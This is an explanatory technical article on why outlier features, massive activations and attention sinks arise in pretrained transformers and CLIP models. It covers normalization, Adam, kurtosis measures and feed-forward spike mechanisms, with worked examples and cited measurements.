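# Why Outlier Features and Superposition Emerge in Large-Scale Pretraining, and Whether Robust Vision Models Share the Cause

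## The question and the background it needs

Outlier features and superposition are patterns in the internal activity of large neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind language models and image recognition systems. An outlier feature is a fixed position in a layer's list of numbers where the value is much larger than those around it. Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions. Both appear without anyone designing them, in networks that have gone through pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large general dataset. Researchers first found outlier features in language models and later in models that process images.

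Why do a few coordinates grow so large? Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) noted in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that mathematical theories of the transformer, the standard design for language models, give no special significance to individual coordinates of its main data path. In practice, some of these coordinates clearly do have special significance.

Another question is why many concepts share directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes single units of a network as often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, which makes it hard to analyze a network unit by unit.

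The last part of the question is whether robust image models show outlier features, or superposition, for the same reason as language models. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reported outlier features in robust image models, meaning those that still perform well when the test photographs differ from the usual benchmark. The paper suggested that large, diverse pretraining data cause both the outliers and the robustness. Comparing the two kinds of model requires some idea of the cause in language models, which is still in dispute.

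### Activation vectors, channels, directions and concepts

When an image or a word passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector. Real ones have hundreds or thousands of entries. Take an invented layer with only four, and suppose that a photograph of a striped shirt produces

$$h = (3,\ 4,\ 1,\ 60).$$

Each of the four positions is a channel. The fourth channel has a value of 60, and if its value is also near 60 for most other photographs, it is an outlier feature.

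A direction is any vector of length one in the same four-dimensional space. Projecting $h$ onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A channel is a direction with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so projecting $h$ onto $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ gives 60, the value of the fourth channel. A direction can also combine channels, as $u = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0)$ does with the first two. Projecting $h$ onto $u$ gives $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$.

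A concept is a property of the input, such as "striped", that one can read off a direction. Suppose two plain shirts produce $(8, -6, 1, 60)$ and $(-8, 6, 1, 60)$. Both project to 0 on $u$, while the striped shirt projects to 5, so a cut-off at 2.5 separates striped from plain. No cut-off on a single channel can do this. In the first channel the striped shirt's 3 lies between the plain shirts' −8 and 8, in the second its 4 lies between −6 and 6, and the other two channels are the same for all three shirts. "Striped" therefore has a direction in this layer but no channel of its own. (With real networks one would want many images of each kind, and the separation is rarely this clean.)

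A four-dimensional space has at most four directions at right angles to one another. If each represents a concept, the direction for a fifth concept must overlap with at least one of them, and a reading of the overlapped concept will also pick up some of the fifth.

### The transformer

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into an activation vector. A Vision Transformer, the image version, starts from square patches of the picture instead. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, alternately attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. For one token, with $h_i$ as the vector that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ as the block's computation, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

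$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)).$$

(In an attention block $F_i$ also takes in the normalized vectors of other tokens.) Unrolling the recurrence gives

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j)).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Each block only adds to it, so if an early block creates an outlier by adding 60 to a channel, the 60 stays there until a later block adds −60.

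RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization, puts the vector on a standard scale before the block uses it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, defined it for a vector of $d$ channels as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_k = \frac{h_k}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} h_m^2}}\; g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is a learned multiplier for channel $k$, the gain. Doubling every entry of $h$ leaves the result unchanged. With all gains at 1, the striped shirt's vector has a root mean square of about 30.1 and comes out as roughly $(0.10,\ 0.13,\ 0.03,\ 1.99)$. Had the fourth channel held 1 instead of 60, the result would have been about $(1.15,\ 1.54,\ 0.38,\ 0.38)$. One large channel thus shrinks all the others, here by a factor of nearly twelve, and the "striped" reading shrinks with them. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the channels and then divides by their standard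 deviation. The two methods agree exactly when the mean is zero.

A pre-norm transformer normalizes only the input to each block, not the running sum. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalized the sum after every addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that at the start of training the post-norm version has large gradients near its output layer, which make a high learning rate unstable, while the pre-norm version does not. Pre-norm is now the standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). However, nothing rescales the running sum between blocks, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) cites observations that its values can grow exponentially with depth. A single normalization after the last block returns the sum to a standard scale before the output.

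The design also makes outlier channels puzzling. Every block first multiplies its normalized input by weight matrices, and it multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it to the stream. We can therefore rotate the stream, describing every vector with a new set of perpendicular axes, and adjust those matrices and the ones at the network's two ends so that the network computes exactly the same function. RMSNorm allows this because a rotation preserves a vector's length and the gains can be merged into the next matrix, as Sun and colleagues point out. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all channels are equal, but that direction favours no particular channel. So a network with a huge fourth channel computes the same function as one in which that activity is spread over all the channels, yet training tends to produce the concentrated version.

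Attention blocks are the only place where information moves between tokens. Each consists of several heads that run in parallel. In a head, three weight matrices turn every token's normalized vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head scores token $j$ from the position of token $i$ by $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

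$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The head's output at token $i$ is the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by these weights. A language model averages over token $i$ and the tokens before it, while an image encoder averages over all patches.

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so an attention head must distribute all of that weight across the tokens even when none of them holds anything useful to it. A weight close to zero also requires a wide gap in scores. With two tokens, a weight of 0.01 on one of them requires a gap of about 4.6, and a weight of 0.0001 requires about 9.2.

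Feed-forward blocks process each token's vector separately. They multiply it by a matrix to produce a longer internal vector, apply a nonlinear function to the entries of that vector, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the original length. The nonlinearity favours particular coordinates of the internal vector, but not particular channels of the residual stream.

### How a ResNet differs

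Many image encoders are residual networks, or ResNets, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A ResNet block also adds its output to its input, $y = F(x) + x$, but $F$ consists of convolutions, small filters that slide over the picture, and each channel is a map with one value for each location. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative number in the sum with zero. Because ReLU acts on each channel separately, rotating the axes would change what the network computes, so the design of a ResNet's body gives its channels a special status.

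A ResNet's running sum is also less durable. ReLU sets its negative values to zero after every block, and the number of channels changes at several points, where the sum can't simply be copied to the next block. ResNets use batch normalization, which takes its statistics from a whole batch of training images, while RMSNorm uses only the vector it is normalizing. The original ResNet has no attention. At the end, it averages each channel over all locations and passes the averages to a linear classifier.

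In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the final averaging step in CLIP's ResNets with a single transformer-style attention layer. These ResNets are not transformers, but their last layer uses softmax attention, so an explanation of outliers that rests on softmax could in principle apply to that layer.

### Adam and weight decay

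Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight by the same multiple of its own gradient. Adam, the method that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and takes the step

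$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The full method also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about $\alpha$, because it divides each gradient by an estimate of that gradient's own usual size.

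Adam does this division separately for each weight, along the network's existing axes. If one rotates a transformer's residual stream and adjusts the weight matrices to compensate, SGD trains the rotated network just as it would have trained the original, but Adam takes different steps. Adam therefore introduces a dependence on the channels that the architecture lacks, which makes it an obvious possible cause of outlier features.

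Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step, in addition to the update that lowers the loss. A weight drifts towards zero unless the loss gradient keeps counteracting this shrinkage. The older practice was to add a penalty on squared weights to the loss, which is equivalent under SGD. Loshchilov and Hutter showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) that the two methods differ under Adam. Adam divides the penalty's gradient along with the loss gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. Their variant, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately and at the same rate for all weights. It has become the default in many software frameworks, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026).

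The optimizer matters when comparing image models. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their ResNets with SGD, while Radford and colleagues trained all CLIP models, including the ResNets, with Adam and decoupled weight decay. A CLIP ResNet therefore differs from a ResNet trained by the original recipe in both optimizer and data.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and CLIP

A language model is pretrained to predict the next token. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data and the dataset can be enormous. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, narrower dataset. For image models that dataset is often ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.28 million labelled training photographs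 in 1,000 classes. The alternative to pretraining and fine-tuning is supervised training from scratch, in which the network starts from random weights and learns only from the labelled images.

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learns from images paired with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million such pairs. To cover a broad range of subjects they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, and they took at most 20,000 pairs per query. Two networks train together, an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $t$, and both end in a linear projection to vectors of the same length, called embeddings. For a batch of $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with captions $c_1, \dots, c_N$, the method computes the similarity of every image to every caption,

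$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cos\big(f(x_i),\, t(c_j)\big),$$

where the cosine is the projection of one embedding onto the other after both have been scaled to length one, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

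The first term is small when image $i$ resembles its own caption more than any other caption in the batch, and the second is small when caption $i$ resembles its own image more than any other image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

CLIP's loss depends on the embeddings only through cosines, and rotating both vectors in the same way does not change their cosine. Neither the ResNets nor the transformers apply a ReLU after the final projection. CLIP's output therefore raises the same puzzle as the residual stream, because neither the loss nor the last layer explains why any channel would stand out.

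After training, CLIP can sort images into classes it has no labelled examples for. This is zero-shot classification. For each class $k$ one writes a caption $c_k$ such as "A photo of a lion", passes it through the text encoder, scales the embedding to length one and divides it by $\tau$. The resulting vectors, stacked as rows, form a matrix $W$ with one row per class and one column per channel. The score of class $k$ for an image $x$ is then

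$$\text{logit}_k(x) = \left[\,W\,\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\,\right]_k,$$

and the highest score wins. This is an ordinary linear classifier, except that its weights come from captions and not from labelled images. Up to the factor $1/\tau$, every row of $W$ is a direction in the image encoder's output space, so classifying a photograph as a lion means reading the concept "lion" off a direction by projection, just as with the striped shirt. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 differently worded captions per class. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy, level with the original ResNet-50, without having trained on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs.

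## What counts as an outlier feature

Researchers have used "outlier feature" and similar names for several different things. Some are channels, others are single numbers at single tokens, and two are tokens. To interpret a claim that a model "has outliers", a reader therefore needs to know which kind was measured and how.

### Early finds in BERT-type models

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for outliers in the weights of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, and its relatives. BERT is post-norm, so each layer's output comes straight out of LayerNorm, and the size of a channel depends heavily on its learned gain and the learned bias that LayerNorm adds. The researchers counted a channel as an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average over channels, in at least half of the layers.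 In BERT-base, only channels 308 and 381 of the 768 met this rule. RoBERTa and BERT-large needed looser rules. In a brief check, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in the outlier channels.

Two public copies of BERT-base, from different repositories, had outliers in different channels and with different signs, so the architecture evidently does not determine which channel becomes an outlier.

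In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found the same kind of channel using cosine similarity. A cosine is a sum with one term per channel, so they could compute each channel's share of the average cosine between random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, another language model, one channel accounted for 99.6% of that average. In the last layer, channel 667 averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They called such channels rogue dimensions and found that one to five of them often dominated the similarity measures in the transformers they tested.

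### Channels that are large for most tokens

The most cited definition comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to store language models in less memory and multiply their matrices in 8-bit integers. The usual method scales a list of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds. If the largest is 60, one step is about 0.47, and every entry below about 0.24 rounds to zero. *LLM.int8()* therefore had to find the large channels and handle them separately.

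Their definition counts a channel as an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. They chose the magnitude threshold because the 8-bit model stopped losing accuracy once the method kept every channel with a value that large in 16-bit precision. They set the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier feature. The next candidate in that model was large in only one layer. The thresholds are reasonable for that purpose, but they aren't fundamental.

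By this count, models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven outlier features. In the larger models, outliers affected about 75% of token positions. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six channels. Nearly every outlier channel was always positive or always negative.

Whether a feature counts as an outlier also depends on where it is measured. Dettmers and colleagues measured the vectors that enter the weight matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. In a pre-norm transformer, most of these vectors have just passed through normalization, so a value of 6 there is not comparable to a 6 in the residual stream.

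Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, describe much the same pattern in the residual stream of recent models. They call it a residual sink, meaning a fixed channel that stays large for most tokens, whatever the input. They average each channel's absolute value over all tokens, layers and inputs, then pick out the channels with the highest averages, without setting a numerical cut-off. In Qwen3-Next, channel 1572 is consistently larger than all others across tokens, even though the largest activation anywhere is only 38.5.

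### Massive activations

A massive activation is the value of a single channel at a single token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun et al., 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the largest values are around 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in a layer, of which at most four are massive.

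Massive activations occur at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear only at the first token, in channels 2100 and 4743. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, in channels 1415 and 2533. In some other models, including Mixtral-8x7B, they also appear at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 definition to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, respectively, none of which was a channel with massive activations. This is good evidence that the two phenomena can be separate, but one channel can also hold a massive activation and be a residual sink. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues found that channels 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, and that channel 1423 is also large at most other tokens.

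### Attention sinks and high-norm tokens

An attention sink is a token that receives a great deal of attention whatever its content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold test. With $a_{ij}$ as the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $L$ tokens in all, token $j$ is a sink if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ij} > \tau\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ik},$$

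where $\tau$ is a large number, 1,000 in one earlier study. Every token hands out attention weights that sum to one, so $\mu$ is always exactly 1. And no token can collect more than $L$, so with $\tau = 1{,}000$ a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can't contain a sink at all. The threshold only makes sense for long texts.

The survey defines a sink as a token that receives heavy attention but carries little information. The second condition is needed because heavy attention to an important word may be warranted. The usual sinks are the first token and punctuation in language models, the special markers that open and separate passages in BERT, and patches of plain background in Vision Transformers. Sinks often coincide with the tokens that have massive activations, but a sink is a pattern in the attention weights and has no channel.

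A high-norm token is an image patch whose activation vector is unusually long. A single massive activation can produce one. For example, a vector of 512 channels with values near 1 has a length of about 23, and raising one channel to 200 increases the length to about 201. But doubling every channel also doubles the length without making any channel stand out, so length alone cannot show that a patch contains an outlier feature.

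| | Tokens | Channels | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature (2022 definition) | At least 6% of positions, about 75% in larger models | A few fixed ones, at most 7 in models up to 13 billion parameters | At least 25% of layers, all of them in larger models |
| Massive activation | Very few: the first token, some punctuation, some weak words | A few fixed ones, often two | Mostly intermediate layers |
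| Residual sink | Most | A few fixed ones | Large on average over all layers |
| Attention sink | The first token, punctuation or background patches | None: a pattern in attention weights | Attention blocks only |
| High-norm token | Some image patches | None in particular: the length of the whole vector | Not part of the definition |

### Kurtosis and the privileged basis

Fixed thresholds such as 6 or 100 depend on a model's overall scale. Activation kurtosis does not. For a vector $h$ with $d$ channels and mean $\bar h$ it is

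$$\mathrm{kurt}(h) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(h_k-\bar h)^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(h_k-\bar h)^2\right)^2}.$$

Extreme values can dominate the numerator of kurtosis because it uses a fourth power, and dividing by the squared variance removes the effect of scale. If the channel values look like draws from a Gaussian, the kurtosis is about 3.

Take 511 channels with standard normal values and one channel with a value of 20. The 511 ordinary channels contribute about 511 to the sum of squares and about 3 × 511 = 1,533 to the sum of fourth powers. The outlier contributes 400 and 160,000. Ignoring the mean, which is only about 0.04, we get

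$$\frac{(1{,}533 + 160{,}000)/512}{\big((511+400)/512\big)^2} \approx \frac{315.5}{3.17} \approx 99.7,$$

and subtracting the mean properly brings this to about 99. One channel in 512 has moved the kurtosis from 3 to 99.

Rotating the vector at random keeps its length at about 30 but spreads the 20 over all 512 channels, with a typical share of $20/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.88$ each. The channels again look like Gaussian draws, now with a variance of 1.78 instead of 1, and the kurtosis falls back to about 3. The rotation removes the large value's alignment with a single channel but loses no information, since the opposite rotation restores the original vector.

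High kurtosis is a sign of a privileged basis, meaning that the channels themselves, and not arbitrary rotations of them, carry special structure. If the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary, as in the theories Elhage and colleagues describe, a kurtosis of 99 would be very unlikely. A kurtosis of 3 rules out a dominant channel, but it doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because individual channels could still have their own meanings while keeping ordinary sizes.

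Kurtosis also does not distinguish a constant outlier from one that depends on the input. If the large channel is 20 for every photograph, it carries no information about any of them, whereas if it is 20 for striped shirts and −20 for plain ones, it encodes a concept perfectly. Each vector has a kurtosis of 99 in both cases. Separating the two requires looking at how the channel varies across inputs, and published outliers differ in this respect. The massive activations in LLaMA2-13B are nearly constant. Over 100 texts, Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured the largest at −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of only 14.6. The rogue dimensions reported in 2021 had both large averages and unusually large variance. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top one from XLNet's last layer, the cosines computed from the remaining channels explained less than 3% of the variation in the original cosines.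 If that channel had been constant, it would have raised all the cosines together, and the remaining channels would still have explained most of the variation.

A second version of kurtosis is in use, and its numbers do not mean quite the same thing. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first compute the root mean square of each channel over $n$ inputs or tokens,

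$$s_j = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}^2},$$

and then take the ratio of the average of $s_j^4$ to the square of the average of $s_j^2$. With equal channels this version gives 1, not 3, and its maximum is $d$. A channel that stays at 20 among 511 ordinary ones again scores about 99. But if the 20 appeared in a different channel for every input, the averaging would even it out and the score would drop to about 1, although every single vector still had a kurtosis of 99. The pooled version detects only channels that are large again and again, which is closer to what most people mean by an outlier feature.

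### Why measures of size can disagree

Kurtosis has an upper limit, which is 510 in the example with 512 channels. Raising the outlier from 20 to 200 lifts the kurtosis from 99 to about 497. Kurtosis can therefore show that a channel dominates, but beyond a point it barely changes as the outlier grows. The max-to-median ratio, which He and colleagues also use, has no upper limit and rises from about 30 to about 300 in the same example.

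That ratio can keep rising even while the outlier shrinks. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained a 51-million-parameter language model and recorded the token with the largest activations throughout training. In layer 5 the ratio rose steadily to about 400, even though the largest channel peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank. The ratio kept rising because the median fell faster than the peak. For example, if a peak falls from 100 to 80 while the median falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio doubles from 200 to 400.

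The root mean square measures the whole vector at a token, and it can also change independently of the outliers. In the 51-million-parameter model, deleting the largest channel changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%, since many other channels were nearly as large. In Pythia-410m, a public model with saved training checkpoints, the three largest channels' share of the vector's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. Yet the root mean square peaked and then declined over the course of training, as the middle-sized channels shrank.

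McClendon and colleagues also note that the absolute threshold of 100 misses the same pattern in small models, where all values are lower. They instead take the largest channel in the layer where the ratio is highest. This works at any scale, but it always selects a channel, even when none is an outlier, so they also measure the gap between the leading channels and the rest.

### Where massive activations occur

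Shangwen Sun and colleagues list five patterns in the massive activations of language models. These activations appear only in intermediate layers, in a few channels, and at a few tokens. The affected channels always spike together, and the ratios between their values stay almost fixed.

The depth pattern arises because each block adds its output to the residual stream. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, two per layer. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds huge values to the residual stream at a few tokens. Later blocks typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less in those channels, so the values stay almost unchanged until block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The channels then return to normal before the output. Other models show the same pattern with small variations. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 creates the spikes and blocks 70 and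 72 cancel them, while Qwen2.5-14B spreads the cancellation over four of its last seven blocks. Searching only the final output of these models would therefore miss the massive activations.

The remaining regularities have a common explanation. In these models a feed-forward block computes two linear readings of its input, passes one of them through a nonlinearity, and multiplies them together. For the spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B the nonlinearity barely changes its input, so the output in channel $k$ is roughly quadratic:

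$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction and $\lambda_k$ is a fixed number set by the weights. Only a few channels have a large $\lambda_k$. All of these share nearly the same $s$, so a token that lines up with $s$ sets them all off at once, and the ratio between any two of them is just the ratio of their $\lambda$ values. Few tokens line up with $s$ closely enough. The earlier measurements by Mingjie Sun's group fit this picture. In LLaMA2-7B the two largest activations averaged 2,557 and −1,507, and each had a standard deviation of 5.5% of its average, as one would expect of two numbers that rise and fall in proportion.

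The description "only in intermediate layers" needs qualifying for newer models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found the sharp jump and long plateau in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but in Qwen3.5 and Gemma the largest values tend to build up gradually and often peak in the later layers. This differs from the rise, plateau and fall in LLaMA2, though it does not rule out a cancellation at the very end.

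### How large they are in recent models

Chen and colleagues ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, and 20 met the 2024 criterion for massive activations. The table below gives some of their measurements, with the ratio calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Largest value | Median at the same token | Ratio | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | No |
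| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,616 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,849 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 | Yes |

The value in Gemma-3-27B-it is more than ten times the largest number that the standard 16-bit floating-point format can hold. The two Qwen3 models are about equal in total size, but the peak is 23 times lower in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token.

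Which models count as having outlier features depends heavily on the definition. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak five times that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only Qwen3-30B-A3B meets the criterion, because Qwen2.5-1.5B's other channels are large as well. Whether a model passes is also less clear-cut than the count of 20 out of 24 makes it seem. The listed peak for Gemma-2-2b, one of the 20, is only 59 times the median at its own token, so the model presumably passes because of another token in that layer.

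Two papers disagree about GPT-OSS. Qiu and colleagues report that it has residual sinks but no massive activations, and they attribute this to the learned sink in each attention head, which means no real token has to act as one. However, Chen and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b. Qiu's group averaged over layers for its plots, but a spike that large should still be visible in the average if it persists over many layers. Perhaps the two groups looked at different model sizes or different tokens. Until someone repeats both measurements on the same checkpoint, GPT-OSS is weak evidence that a learned sink removes massive activations.

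## What outlier features do inside a transformer

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, cites the finding by Mingjie Sun and colleagues that setting even a few of a trained language model's largest activations to zero makes the model collapse. The trained model therefore depends on these activations, but a model that never developed them might have worked just as well. Researchers have linked outlier features to attention, to normalization and to the flow of gradients during training. These explanations overlap, and more than one could be true of the same network.

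### How a feed-forward block creates a spike

The quadratic formula for massive activations follows from SwiGLU, the feed-forward design of LLaMA and many later models. The two readings that it multiplies come from a gate row $g_i$ and an up row $u_i$ of weights in each internal unit $i$, and its nonlinearity is a smooth function called SiLU, applied to the gate reading. A third matrix adds up the products for each channel $k$:

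$$F(\tilde h)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde h)\,(u_i\cdot\tilde h).$$

At the spike tokens, SiLU barely changes the gate value $g_i\cdot\tilde h$, so each unit contributes about $w_{ki}(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h)$. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in the channels that spike, a few units have unusually large $w_{ki}$ and nearly collinear gate and up rows. If $g_i = a s$ and $u_i = b s$ for a direction $s$, the unit contributes $w_{ki}\,ab\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$, and the coefficient $w_{ki}\,ab$ is the channel's $\lambda_k$.

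Squaring makes the block very selective. With 4,096 channels and gains of 1, every normalized vector has a length of 64. A token that points exactly along $s$ has a projection of 64, which squares to 4,096. A token at 60 degrees to $s$ has a projection of 32, which still squares to 1,024. A token with a random direction typically has a projection, and therefore a square, of around 1. The same weights therefore amplify an aligned token thousands of times more than an ordinary one.

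Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, found a similar alignment in the older feed-forward design, which has no gate. They examined an outlier of 880 in an image transformer. Multiplying the strength of the first matrix's dominant direction (18.19) by its alignment with the second matrix's row for that channel (9.18) and with the input (5.62) gives about 938. They estimated 884 after including the nonlinearity.

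The first token of a text aligns with $s$ because it can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1 and the attention block becomes a fixed linear map. In the LLaMA and Qwen models that Shangwen Sun's group tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items became spike tokens when they came first. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their starting values. Full stops and line breaks align with $s$ for a similar reason, since many heads in the early layers attend from these tokens mainly to the tokens themselves, whatever came before them.

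SwiGLU is an efficient amplifier, but outliers also develop without it. The same group trained LLaMA-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and compared their peak activations. The peak was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with an ungated block. With a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block it was 688, and with attention blocks only it was 637. In those last two designs the values built up gradually over many layers. (The paper gives the training budget as 100 billion tokens, although its listed batch size and number of steps imply 10 billion.)

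### Attention sinks and the implicit bias

RMSNorm turns all spike tokens into nearly the same vector. If we ignore the learned gains and the much smaller values in other channels, normalization scales LLaMA2-7B's two largest activations from averages of 2,557 and −1,507 to about 55 and −32, while a median activation shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.004. The next attention block therefore receives almost the same input whatever the word or text, and multiplying that input by the key matrix gives almost the same key. A head can then learn queries that match this key.

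The head also needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. Shangwen Sun's group measured a sink ratio, the share of heads in which some token in the first half of the text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. When they held total attention capacity fixed, the ratio rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 46.0% with 32 heads of 128 dimensions.

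A fixed key of this kind is useful when a head should leave the current token's representation nearly unchanged. The head must still distribute all of its attention, but it can put nearly all of it on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort proposed this no-op hypothesis in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). As Liang and colleagues summarize it, the earlier layers must produce very large values to lower the other tokens' scores enough.

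Suppose the sink's value vector has length 0.01 and every other value vector has length 1. If 99% of the attention weight is on the sink, the head's output has length at most $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.02$, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the other 99 tokens have equal scores, the sink's score must exceed theirs by $\ln(99 \times 99) \approx 9.2$ to receive 99% of the weight.

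The weight on the sink can also take intermediate values. If it is $a$ and the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is $1-a$ times the weighted average over the other tokens, so a larger $a$ shrinks the output. Scaling the output this way may be more common than turning the head off. Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. It seems unlikely that nearly every head is off at once, but they could nearly all be scaling their output.

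If so, a more direct way to control a head's output should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which a small learned function computes from the current token's vector. In Shangwen Sun's experiments, a gate for each channel cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% and the peak activation from 3,818 to 202. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 10.0 with the gates and 10.1 without them. Learned gates that ignored the input left a sink ratio of 42.2% and a peak of 1,922, and gates that depended only on position did little better, so the gates evidently have to respond to the context.

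When a sink's value vector is not quite zero, attending to the sink also adds a nearly constant vector to the head's output, much as a bias term would, because the value vector is nearly the same in every text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues therefore described massive activations as implicit biases. They gave each head an explicit learnable key and value to attend to, and Vemula reports that small GPT-2 models trained this way did not develop massive activations. Liang and colleagues saw a weaker effect from the same kind of change in a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, where the peak activation fell from 823 to 163 and perplexity from 20.04 to 19.79.

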